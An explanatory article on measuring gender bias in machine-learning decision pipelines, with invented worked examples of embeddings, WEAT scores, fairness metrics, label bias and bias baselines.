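# Measuring Gender Bias Added by Learned Representations and Gender Bias Inherited from Data

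## Where gender bias can enter between the data and the decision

Gender bias in an automated decision system is a systematic difference between women and men, either in the system's decisions or in the patterns it has learned. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, and lenders use them to score borrowers. Older systems worked directly from the fields of a form, such as years of experience, income and missed payments. In many newer ones, a trained model first converts the form or résumé into a list of numbers (a representation, or embedding), and a second model works only from that list.

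The embedding step makes it harder to tell where gender bias comes from. If a hiring system invites fewer women than men to interview, the cause may lie in the records of past hiring, in the embedding, or in the rule that turns a score into an invitation. Researchers have measures for each of these, but they tend to call all the results "gender bias".

### From record to decision

Ana, a hypothetical applicant, wants a job as a payroll accountant. Her record, a résumé and a form, lists a degree, seven years of experience and a two-year break in employment. A model called an encoder turns this record into a representation, in this case a vector (an ordered list of numbers). *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes the aim as representations that "make it easier to extract useful information" for a classifier or other predictor. The encoder is often a language model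 that another company trained on text unrelated to payroll. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in this role, as feature extractors that supply a conventional model with its inputs.

Suppose Ana's vector has two numbers, (0.8, 0.3), although real vectors have hundreds or thousands. The downstream classifier, the model that turns a representation into a score, multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 0.6, then adds the results: 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. The firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.60, so it rejects Ana. With a threshold of 0.55, it would have interviewed her on the same record, vector and score.

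Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, write this chain in a compact form:

Z = g(X), R = h(Z), Ŷ = 1 if R ≥ τ

Here X is the record, g the encoder, Z the vector, h the classifier, R the score, τ the threshold and Ŷ the decision. A is gender, which neither g nor h takes as an input. Y is the label, the outcome on file for people whose cases the firm already knows.

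Gender can still enter at every step. The weights 0.5 and 0.6 came from past applicants and their labels, which may just be managers' ratings. If managers rated women below men for equal work, the labels contain label bias, a systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs by gender, and training passes it on to the weights. Ana's employment break may be a proxy, a feature that is not gender but carries information about it. Deleting the gender column leaves proxies in the data, which is why Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call "fairness through unawareness" ineffective. The encoder adds associations from its own training text. The classifier may heavily weight some part of the vector that differs between women and men, and the threshold may fall where many women's scores lie.

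Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identify six sources of harm. Historical bias exists in the world, so it remains even with perfect sampling and measurement. Representation bias means that the data contain too few examples of some group; the term does not refer to vector representations. Measurement bias comes from the choice of features and labels, and aggregation bias from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Evaluation bias arises when the test data or performance metric is poorly suited to the people affected. Deployment bias arises when, for example, a recruiter uses a score for a purpose its designers did not intend.

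### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is useful because position carries meaning. Training on text tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, so "nurse" ends up near "doctor" and far from "gravel". The usual measure of nearness is the angle between two vectors, through its cosine. In the notation of Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of lecture slides, the formula is

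cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

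Suppose a two-dimensional embedding has "woman" at (1, 3), "man" at (3, 1) and "engineer" at (2, 1). The dot product of "engineer" and "man" is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and their lengths are √5 and √10, so the cosine is 7/√50, or about 0.99. For "engineer" and "woman", the dot product is 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 and the cosine is about 0.71. "Engineer" is therefore closer to "man", with a cosine about 0.28 higher. Moving "engineer" to (4, 2) would double both dot products but leave both cosines unchanged, because cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

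A difference like this is the simplest association score, a number that shows how much closer a concept is to one gender than to the other. More elaborate scores are based on the same idea.

### Three meanings of gender bias

People use "gender bias" to mean three things, any of which can occur without the other two. The first is association, where a concept lies closer to one gender, as the 0.28 indicates. The second is recoverability, also known as leakage, which is how accurately someone can predict a person's gender from that person's vector. Auditors measure it by training a probe, a separate classifier whose only task is to predict gender. The third is unequal decisions. Association scores and recoverability are intrinsic metrics, which need only the representation or the model, while measures of unequal decisions are extrinsic and need the results of a task.

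*Association alone.* Suppose the encoder uses the embedding above, in which "engineer" leans towards "man", and represents each résumé by the average of its word vectors. If the women and men who apply use the same words in the same proportions, and none of those words is gendered, the two sets of vectors have the same distribution. No probe can then predict an applicant's gender from the vectors better than by guessing, and a classifier that uses only these vectors will select women and men at the same rate. "Engineer" still leans towards "man", but this affects women's and men's résumés equally.

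Gender can be recoverable from a representation without any gender association or difference in selection rates. Suppose "woman" is at (1, 1), "man" at (1, −1) and "engineer" at (1, 0). The cosine of "engineer" with both "woman" and "man" is 0.71, so it is not associated with either. Suppose also that the second number in an applicant's vector is positive for every woman and negative for every man, perhaps because résumés mention women's or men's sports teams, while the first number has the same distribution in both groups. A probe can then recover gender perfectly, but selection rates are equal if the classifier gives the second number a weight of zero.

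Unequal decision thresholds can introduce bias on their own. In the last set of word positions, "engineer" is equally close to both genders. Suppose the applicants' vectors also contain no information about gender, but the firm sets the threshold at 0.60 for women and 0.50 for men. More men would get interviews, and inspecting the embedding would not reveal the bias.

The last case needed a rule that uses gender from outside the vector because, if the vectors have the same distribution for women and men, so does anything that depends on the vectors alone, including the score and the decision. Parikh and colleagues give the short proof. With one classifier and one threshold for everybody, a difference in selection rates therefore means that the vectors hold at least some information about gender. But vectors can hold such information without producing a difference in selection rates, as the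 sports-team example shows. A probe can also recover gender when the encoder hasn't learned gender as such. If more men than women in the pool hold a forklift licence, a probe can predict gender better than chance from a vector that records only the licence, which may be a proper basis for the classifier's decision if the job is in a warehouse.

Association scores are also based on words about a group, whereas a decision system handles records from the group's members. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) illustrate this difference with a thought experiment in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. Four groups, from the north, east, west and south, write short texts that a model must sort by sentiment. Each group uses the name of one other group as a negative word, and southerners use "northern" that way. Removing the negative association from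 "northern" does not help northerners, who never write the word, and it harms southerners, because the model now misreads their complaints. The correction would help northerners only if they used the word about themselves in a way that others did not.

### Measuring unequal decisions

Work on hiring and credit repeatedly uses four measures of unequal decisions. All four can be computed for a hypothetical firm that has screened 100 women and 100 men. Here, "suitable" means that the person's file records a positive outcome, though the record may be wrong.

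| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as suitable | 40 | 60 |
| Suitable and invited | 28 | 48 |
| Recorded as unsuitable | 60 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and invited | 6 | 12 |
| All invited | 34 | 60 |

The demographic parity gap is the rate of favourable decisions for women minus the rate for men. Here it is 0.34 − 0.60 = −0.26, and the minus sign means that women receive favourable decisions less often. Many toolkits drop the sign and print 0.26, which doesn't show which group does worse.

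The ratio of selection rates divides the same two numbers, giving 0.34 / 0.60 = 0.57. Guidelines from 1978 by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, unless the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The agency is moving to withdraw these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the change to take effect. The four-fifths figure is also used well beyond employment law as a general test of fairness, but Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation of a software toolkit, warns that it has no validity in those settings.

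Unlike the previous two measures, the equal opportunity gap takes account of who was suitable. Hardt and colleagues introduced the idea with a loan example, in which people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, which is the rate of favourable decisions among people whose recorded outcome is positive. The rate is 28/40 = 0.70 for women and 48/60 = 0.80 for men, so the gap is −0.10.

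The equalized odds gap also uses the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative recorded outcome who nevertheless get a favourable decision. That is 6/60 = 0.10 for women and 12/40 = 0.30 for men, a difference of −0.20. Conventions for combining the two differences vary. Fairlearn takes the larger in absolute size, which gives 0.20. The formula in *About Algorithmic Fairness*, Fidelity's documentation for another library, reverses the sign of one difference before averaging them, so here they partly cancel and leave 0.05. An equalized odds gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the formula.

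These measures can also show a gap when gender cannot be recovered from the representation, a case the sports-team example did not cover. Suppose a new encoder removes all information about gender and the firm invites 50 women and 50 men, so the parity gap is zero. The file lists 40 suitable women and 60 suitable men, and the invitations might go to 36 of those women and 45 of those men. The true positive rates are then 0.90 and 0.75, and the equal opportunity gap is 0.15 in favour of women.

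All these calculations assume two groups, because most datasets record gender as binary. Cabello and colleagues note that the great majority of research on bias in language technology also treats it as binary. In 2025, US employers lost the option of reporting non-binary employees in their workforce returns to the EEOC, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC proposes rescinding employer data reporting requirements* (2026). A person outside the two categories is either left out of the calculation or counted in the wrong group. The arithmetic would allow more groups (Fairlearn subtracts the lowest selection rate from the highest, however many groups there are), but a rate based on only a few people is unreliable.

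### Inherited and introduced bias

The invented file lists 40% of women and 60% of men as suitable, a gap of −0.20 that exists before any encoder processes the data. Inherited bias is bias, like this gap, that an auditor can measure in the labels, the features or the corpus (the text used to train the encoder) before applying the encoder.

Whether to call the 20-point gap "bias" is partly a moral judgement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not", and no calculation can determine whether it should. If the labels are ratings from prejudiced managers, the gap is an error in the data. If the labels are accurate, the gap may still reflect unequal access to training, and people disagree about whether an employer should be responsible for that.

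Introduced bias is the change in a bias measure when a representation replaces a baseline, with everything else held fixed. The term has no meaning until the auditor specifies both the measure and the baseline. Suppose the firm runs its 200 applicants through a second system that uses the original columns of the form instead of the vector, but keeps the same labels, type of classifier and 94 interview places. This system invites 36 women, 26 of them suitable, and 58 men, 48 of them suitable.

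| Measure | Original columns | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Equal opportunity gap | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Equalized odds gap (larger difference) | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Did the embedding introduce bias against women? By demographic parity it did, 4 points of it. By equal opportunity it removed 5.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The embedding system's parity gap is 6 points wider than the gap of −0.20 in the recorded labels, but attributing all of that difference to the encoder would include whatever the classifier and the threshold contributed. If the baseline is strict equality, the gap is the full 26 points, which includes the disparity already in the data. Association scores have the same ambiguity, since "engineer" may be closer to "man" than it would be in an even-handed embedding, yet no more closely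 associated with it than in the corpus. Deciding which baseline suits which purpose is a large question about the data.

The remedy for gender bias depends on where the bias enters. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a model that rarely predicts that women are suitable job candidates. He also collects many more records of women, but sees no change. His labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are slanted in the same way as the old ones, so he needed better labels rather than more records. If the gap had appeared only when vectors replaced the original columns, he would have needed to change the encoder. If the gap were large at one threshold but negligible at another that served the firm equally well, moving the threshold might have been enough.

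Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, argue for this approach in general. They recommend finding the choice in the pipeline that plausibly produced the disparity, changing it, and measuring again. More commonly, people pick a fairness metric and force the finished model to satisfy it. The paper warns that a correction in the wrong place can reduce accuracy unnecessarily, or improve the metric without fixing the underlying problem. In the invented firm, an auditor who blamed the encoder and went back to the original columns would reduce the parity gap from 26 points to 22, but two suitable women would lose their interviews.

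## Measuring the bias already in the data

An auditor can measure inherited bias from the training file or corpus alone. In a table of applicants or borrowers, the auditor counts the women and men, compares their rates of positive outcomes, and tests how much the other columns reveal about gender. In text, the auditor counts how often an occupation appears near words for women and near words for men. The arithmetic is simple, but a figure such as "40% of women are suitable" doesn't show whether the labels are right or what figure the auditor should have expected.

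### Checks on a table of records

The invented firm's file has equal numbers of women and men, which is unusual. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures imbalance as men's share of the records minus women's. Researchers use Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its imbalance is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Its outcomes also differ by gender, with 31% of the men and 11% of the women earning more than $50,000. Women's rate minus men's is −0.20, a gap as large as the one in the firm's file.

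To look for proxies for gender, Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict gender from the other columns and report its AUC. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC for the Adult dataset is 0.93, so deleting its gender column would do little to hide gender.

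Gender shares are the easiest of these figures to compute, and they may be the least informative. Ceccon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which scores people by a weighted sum of their features, on the Adult dataset. When they removed 80% of the women from the training data, the difference between men's and women's true positive rates rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. It didn't reach 0.21 until they removed every woman. They warn against using this result to excuse neglecting inclusion, and suggest prioritizing testing over training when records of women are scarce.

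### Wrong labels or different groups

The firm's file records 40% of women and 60% of men as suitable. Suppose that managers never overrate an unsuitable woman, but fail a fraction f of the suitable ones. If p is the true share of suitable women, then

0.40 = p × (1 − f)

One solution is p = 0.40 and f = 0, meaning the labels are correct and the groups differ. Another is p = 0.60 and f = 1/3, meaning women are as suitable as men and managers missed one suitable woman in three. Both produce the same file, so no statistic computed from the label rates can distinguish them.

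Comparing women and men who have the same degree and experience also doesn't establish whether the data is biased. Any remaining gap may reflect a skill the file omits, and the comparison may hide a gap that arose because earlier managers gave women less experience.

Ceccon and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no outside data. It is the average of two comparisons of a trained model's rankings. The first compares how well the model separates positive from negative cases among men with how well it does so among women. The second compares how reliably it ranks positive men above negative women with how reliably it ranks positive women above negative men. When the researchers planted wrong labels, the average rose clearly in nearly every dataset. They concede, however, that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from data that accurately record a difference between groups,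 so a high value is only a reason to investigate the labels.

Only a measurement that doesn't share the managers' errors could settle the question. The firm could ask outside assessors to rate a sample of work with the names removed. It could also count payroll mistakes, or hire a few people whom the ratings would have excluded and see how they perform. If the assessors found that 20 of the 60 women on file as unsuitable were in fact suitable, and found no such errors for men, the second solution would be the right one. A lender can replace a loan officer's opinion with actual repayment, though only for people who received a loan. Second measurements can also be biased. Sales figures, for example, depend on which clients a manager hands out. This is a good reason to follow Ceccon and colleagues' advice to seek more than one outcome variable.

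Without such evidence, an auditor can still work out how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For the firm, f = 0.1 implies that 44% of women are suitable and f = 0.2 implies 50%, so the conclusion that fewer women than men are suitable holds until f reaches one third. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply this kind of sensitivity analysis to tools that are meant to predict reoffending but are assessed using arrest records. On two criminal justice datasets, they found that even small label biases could cast doubt on a fairness conclusion. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) extends the approach to other fairness metrics and other faults in the data, such as missing groups of people. The auditor sets a limit on the fault's strength, solves an optimisation problem for the metric, and repeats this for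 other limits.

Wrong labels also distort the metrics that use them. The firm invited 28 of the 40 women labelled suitable, a true positive rate of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for men. Suppose 20 of the women labelled unsuitable were in fact suitable. The firm invited six of the women labelled unsuitable, and anywhere from none to all of those six could be among the 20. The true positive rate for women would then be between 28/60 (0.47) and 34/60 (0.57), and the equal opportunity gap would be between −0.33 and −0.23, rather than the −0.10 calculated from the recorded labels.

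*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and demonstrates it with models that outline regions of an image. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, even though the gap against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

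Ceccon and colleagues also tested how biased labels affect a classifier. In Adult's training and validation data, they changed a fraction of the high-earning women's labels from positive to negative and left the men's labels unchanged. They trained each model ten times and scored it on test data with the original labels. They reverse the sign of both the equal opportunity gap, which they call EO, and the demographic parity gap by subtracting the women's rate from the men's, so positive numbers mean that women do worse.

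| Share of women's positive labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO, logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| EO, random forest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Demographic parity, logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demographic parity, random forest | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Flipping a fifth of the labels worsened the logistic regression's EO as much as removing every woman from the training data did. Demographic parity hardly changed, even when all the labels were flipped. This contrast is about as large for the random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) as for the logistic regression, so the choice of model does not explain it.

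The two metrics are calculated over different groups of women. EO covers only women who earn above $50,000, and the random forest's true positive rate for them fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Demographic parity covers all women, of whom these high earners are only 11%. A fall of 0.50 among 11% of women lowers the selection rate for all women by about 0.06, which accounts for the whole observed change. The rate could not have fallen much further, because the model selected few women to begin with. Where positive labels are rare in a group, a model can reject almost everyone in it who qualifies while demographic parity changes by only a few percentage points.

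The damage was visible in EO because the researchers had kept the original test labels. An employer or lender usually has only the biased labels. If every positive label for women were flipped, the file would contain no women labeled successful, and nobody could compute their true positive rate. If 80% were flipped at random, the measured rate would still be low, but it would be based on a fifth as many women. Real labeling errors are seldom random. If managers underrate women with career breaks in particular, a model trained on the ratings learns to reject those women, and the rejections count as correct when the model is tested against the same ratings. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the test labels, so it is the same with either set.

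Whether biased labels harm only the group they target depends on how well the other features act as proxies for group membership. In Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, the features predict race poorly, with an AUC of 0.69. Flipping all the favourable labels of African-American defendants cut the logistic regression's true positive rate for them from 0.68 to 0.07. It also cut the rate for white defendants from 0.85 to 0.22, because the model could not separate the groups well enough to apply the harsher rule to only one of them. EO, the gap between the two rates, went from 0.17 to 0.15, which looks like a slight improvement. In Adult, where the features predict gender well, flipping women's favourable labels left the men's rate at about 0.60.

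### Counting gendered words in text

A corpus has no outcome column, but its words can associate an occupation with one gender. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, use a simple ratio:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times that occupation or activity o occurs with gender g, and the sum is over all the genders counted. If "architect" appears in the same sentence as a word for a woman 300 times and a word for a man 900 times, the ratio for women is 300/1,200 = 0.25.

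Part of that imbalance may have nothing to do with architects, since many corpora mention men more often in general. Dividing each count by the total number of words for that gender before taking the share corrects for this. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of the places that language models associate with women and men, uses a similar correction. If the corpus contains 1 million words for women and 2.5 million for men, the rates per million are 300 and 360, and women's share rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The corrected share shows how unusual architects are compared with the rest of the corpus, while the uncorrected share describes the text about architects that a model is trained on.

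In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) counted gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as an occupation in Dolma, the training data for the open language model OLMo. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations leaned towards women, most strongly "homemaker", at 85%.

A cruder measure leaves occupations out and compares the totals of gendered words. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, include one in a pipeline for checking and correcting training text. For M groups, their representation score is

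DR = ½ Σ |share of group g − 1/M|

With two genders, the bias score runs from 0, when each has an equal share of the gendered words, to 0.5, when only one appears. Researchers tested the score on a 50-million-token sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia, and on a version that other researchers had neutralised by replacing gendered nouns and changing "he" and "she" to "they". The original contained about 592,000 words for men and 235,000 for women, so men's share was 71.6% and the score was 0.216. The neutralised version scored 0.145, so words for men still made up 64.5% of the gendered words that remained.

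The score therefore moved in the right direction on deliberately altered text. However, it would miss stereotypes that balance out across a corpus. If every nurse is "she" and every engineer is "he", the corpus still scores 0 as long as the totals match. A better score also did not guarantee a better model. Görge and colleagues lowered the original text's score to 0.080 by swapping gendered words, then fine-tuned three language models on the result. Several bias benchmarks improved, but in some cases they improved as much or more when the researchers fine-tuned the same models on unaltered sentences.

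### Three baselines

Suppose women are 40% of architects in the real population and 25% in a corpus, as in the count above. A model trained on that corpus writes stories about architects, and 32% of the characters are women.

| Baseline | Women's share | Model's 32% compared with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 50% | 18 points lower | Biased towards men |
| Training data | 25% | 7 points higher | Reduces bias |
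| Real population | 40% | 8 points lower | Amplifies bias |

Two people can both be right when one reports that the model "amplifies bias" and the other that it "reduces bias" in the same stories, because they may be using different standards of comparison. Zhao and colleagues use the training data as their standard. In their best-known example, women were the cooks in about two thirds of the training images of cooking and in 84% of a model's predictions, so by that standard the model amplified the bias.

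Even with the same baseline, "amplification" can mean different things. Zhao and colleagues count a change as amplification when it favours the gender that was already in the majority. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the corpus from women's share in the output, and call any positive result amplification. In the invented example of the architects, the change is a 7-point reduction in bias by the first method and a 7-point amplification by the second.

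The OLMo results show how much the choice of baseline matters. In architecture and engineering, Dolma's distance from an even split was 0.31 towards men, and the basic model's was 0.38 in the same direction. In the version tuned to follow instructions and match human preferences, women's share was 51 points higher than in the corpus, which put it 0.20 from an even split, towards women. The tuned model is therefore less biased than its training text by the equality baseline, but it departs from that text much further than the basic model does. Some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts, because the basic model completed unfinished sentences while the tuned one answered questions.

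"Training data" can refer to data from any of several training stages. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers without specifying their gender. In the data for the model's first round of fine-tuning, words for women were 7.7% more common than words for men, yet most of the 15 occupations they examined occurred mainly with men. After that round, the odds that the model would make a character a woman were 2.3 times those of the base model. Neither pattern in the data explains this increase. The model also chose women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs. Gadhia and colleagues use those statistics as a reference point and say they are not a target.

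Each baseline serves a different purpose. Comparing a model's output with its training data shows what the model added. Comparing it with population figures shows whether it misrepresents the world, but only if those figures describe the relevant people. The US category used for "scientist" in the OLMo 3 study, for example, is broad, covering all life, physical and social science occupations. Equality is a goal, and anyone who uses it as a baseline has to defend it on moral or legal grounds. For the invented firm, the applicant pool, which was half women, matters more than the national share of women among accountants.

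## Association scores computed on embeddings

Word counts describe patterns in a corpus, and association scores measure the corresponding patterns in the vectors that an encoder has learned from it. A score based on one pair of gender words, like the 0.28 for "engineer", is fragile because words have several uses. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Most published scores therefore average over sets of words.

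### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasantness, and treat faster pairing as a sign of closer association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of speed. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as two groups of occupations, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words for men and words for women.

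The score of one target word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose A contains "man" at (1, 0) and "he" at (0.8, −0.6), while B contains "woman" at (0, 1) and "she" at (−0.6, 0.8). X contains "engineer" and "mechanic", and Y contains "librarian" and "nurse". All the vectors have length 1, so each cosine is a dot product. The cosines of "engineer" with "man" and "he" are 0.96 and 0.60, which average 0.78. Its cosines with "woman" and "she" are 0.28 and −0.352, which average −0.036. The score for "engineer" is the difference between these averages, 0.78 − (−0.036) = 0.816.

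| Set | Word | Vector | Mean cosine with A | Mean cosine with B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | engineer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.780 | −0.036 | 0.816 |
| X | mechanic | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.540 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| Y | librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.300 | 0.540 | −0.240 |
| Y | nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.036 | 0.780 | −0.816 |

The mean score is 0.528 in X and −0.528 in Y, a difference of 1.056. WEAT divides this by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores, which is 0.601 here, to get the effect size:

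d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / standard deviation over X and Y = 1.056 / 0.601 = 1.76

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2, according to an earlier draft of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*.

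A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a result. Its statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum in Y, which is 1.056 − (−1.056) = 2.112. The auditor recomputes this statistic for all six ways of dividing the same four occupations between X and Y, with two in each. Only the original division reaches 2.112, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. (The published formula counts only divisions that exceed the original, which would give 0.) An effect size of 1.76 is therefore weak evidence here, because four words allow only six divisions, while two sets of eight words allow 12,870.

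Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe word vectors trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. The effect size d was 1.81 with men's and women's names as targets and career and family words as attributes, and 1.24 with science and arts words as targets and male and female terms as attributes. A related score for individual occupations correlated at 0.90 with women's share of the workers in 50 US occupations. These associations partly track the actual workforce, and whether that counts as bias depends on the baseline.

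Researchers still use WEAT on hiring text. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to job titles and full job descriptions, using two recent embedding models, and finds stereotypical associations.

### Projection on a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and measured how far each occupation lay along the resulting direction. In word vectors trained on Google News, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "bookkeeper" was also among the top dozen. "Maestro" and "skipper" lay furthest towards "he". The positions had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

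To depend less on one pair, they took ten, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference within each. A principal component analysis then found the one direction, g, that accounts for most of the variation in those differences. Their summary score for a set N of words that ought to be neutral is

DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|^c over N

The exponent c sets how strict DirectBias is. With c = 1, the score is an average of absolute cosines, and it was 0.08 for 327 occupations. In the worked example, "man" minus "woman" and "he" minus "she" both lie along (1, −1), so that is the gender direction. The absolute cosines are 0.48, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.48, which gives a DirectBias of 0.31. Using absolute values prevents male and female leanings from cancelling, but it also hides which gender a word leans towards.

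Projection and WEAT are closely related. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) shows that a word's projection equals its WEAT score when there is a single pair of gender words and the vectors have length 1. Weaknesses in the choice of gender words therefore affect both measures.

### Sentences and whole documents

Hiring systems encode résumés rather than isolated words. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted WEAT into the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie." and computes the same formulas on the sentence vectors. For the association of names with career and family, d was 1.74 when the encoder averaged GloVe word vectors, but 0.08 for BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its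 context.

Other results cast doubt on whether the test shows that BERT has lost the stereotype. Maths and science should contrast with the arts in much the same way, but BERT's p-value was 0.00001 on the maths test and 0.14 on the science test. For GPT, another language model, the p-values were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may not be as neutral as intended, or that cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for such encoders.

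The result also depends on which of a model's vectors the auditor uses. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, ran the science and arts test on a version of BERT and found effect sizes of −0.23 for words on their own, 0.11 for whole sentences and 1.02 for the word's vector within the sentence. An auditor should therefore test the vector that the hiring system passes to its classifier.

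Association scores can be computed from real documents instead of templates. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of embeddings for recruitment, uses online biographies labelled by gender and occupation. The score for each occupation is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a man's biography and a woman's, averaged over all such pairs. Yadav interprets a higher score as less bias.

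That reading has a problem. For vectors of length 1, the mean cosine equals the dot product of the two groups' centroids, where a centroid is the average of a group's vectors. Suppose that women's and men's biographies have identical distributions, so gender makes no difference at all. If the shared centroid has length 0.9, the score is 0.81. If another encoder spreads all biographies further apart and the centroid has length 0.7, the score is 0.49, which would look like far more bias. Comparing the mean similarity within each gender with the similarity between genders avoids this:

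½(m̄ · m̄ + f̄ · f̄) − m̄ · f̄ = ½ |m̄ − f̄|²

Here m̄ and f̄ are the centroids for men and women. The result is half the squared distance between them, which is zero for both encoders.

Yadav's other score uses StereoSet, a collection of sentences, each with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. The score is the context's mean similarity to the stereotypical completions minus its mean similarity to the anti-stereotypical ones. If "My sister works as a" had a cosine of 0.71 with the "nurse" completion and 0.68 with the "surgeon" one, it would contribute 0.03. The subtraction cancels some of the encoder's general tendency to give texts similar embeddings. However, a completion may also be more similar to the context because it is a more common word or fits the sentence better.

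### Scores for tabular records

A table of borrowers contains no words for women or men, but the formulas can do without them. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, rewrite a word's score as a dot product with the difference between the two attribute centroids. Doing the same for the target sets gives

mean score in X − mean score in Y = (x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄)

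An auditor can let A and B be the vectors of women and men, and X and Y the vectors of people with positive and negative recorded outcomes. Dividing the association score by the lengths of the two differences in mean vectors, X minus Y and A minus B, gives the cosine between an outcome direction and a gender direction. A negative value means that women's records lie, on average, further towards the negative outcomes than men's. This adaptation of WEAT has no standard data or conventional thresholds, so it is mainly useful for comparing representations of the same people.

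The vectors now represent the applicants themselves. This avoids the mismatch Cabello and colleagues described between words about a group and records from its members, but it makes the score depend on the labels. The invented firm's file lists 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men as suitable. Suppose its encoder gives each applicant two numbers. The first is 1 for suitable applicants and −1 for the rest, and the second is 1 for women and −1 for men.

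The women's centroid is (−0.2, 1) and the men's is (0.2, −1), so the gender direction is (−0.4, 2). The centroids for suitable and unsuitable people are (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0.2), so the outcome direction is (2, −0.4). The cosine between the two directions is −1.6/4.16 = −0.38. Yet this encoder keeps gender and suitability in separate coordinates, and the score is negative only because fewer women than men are recorded as suitable.

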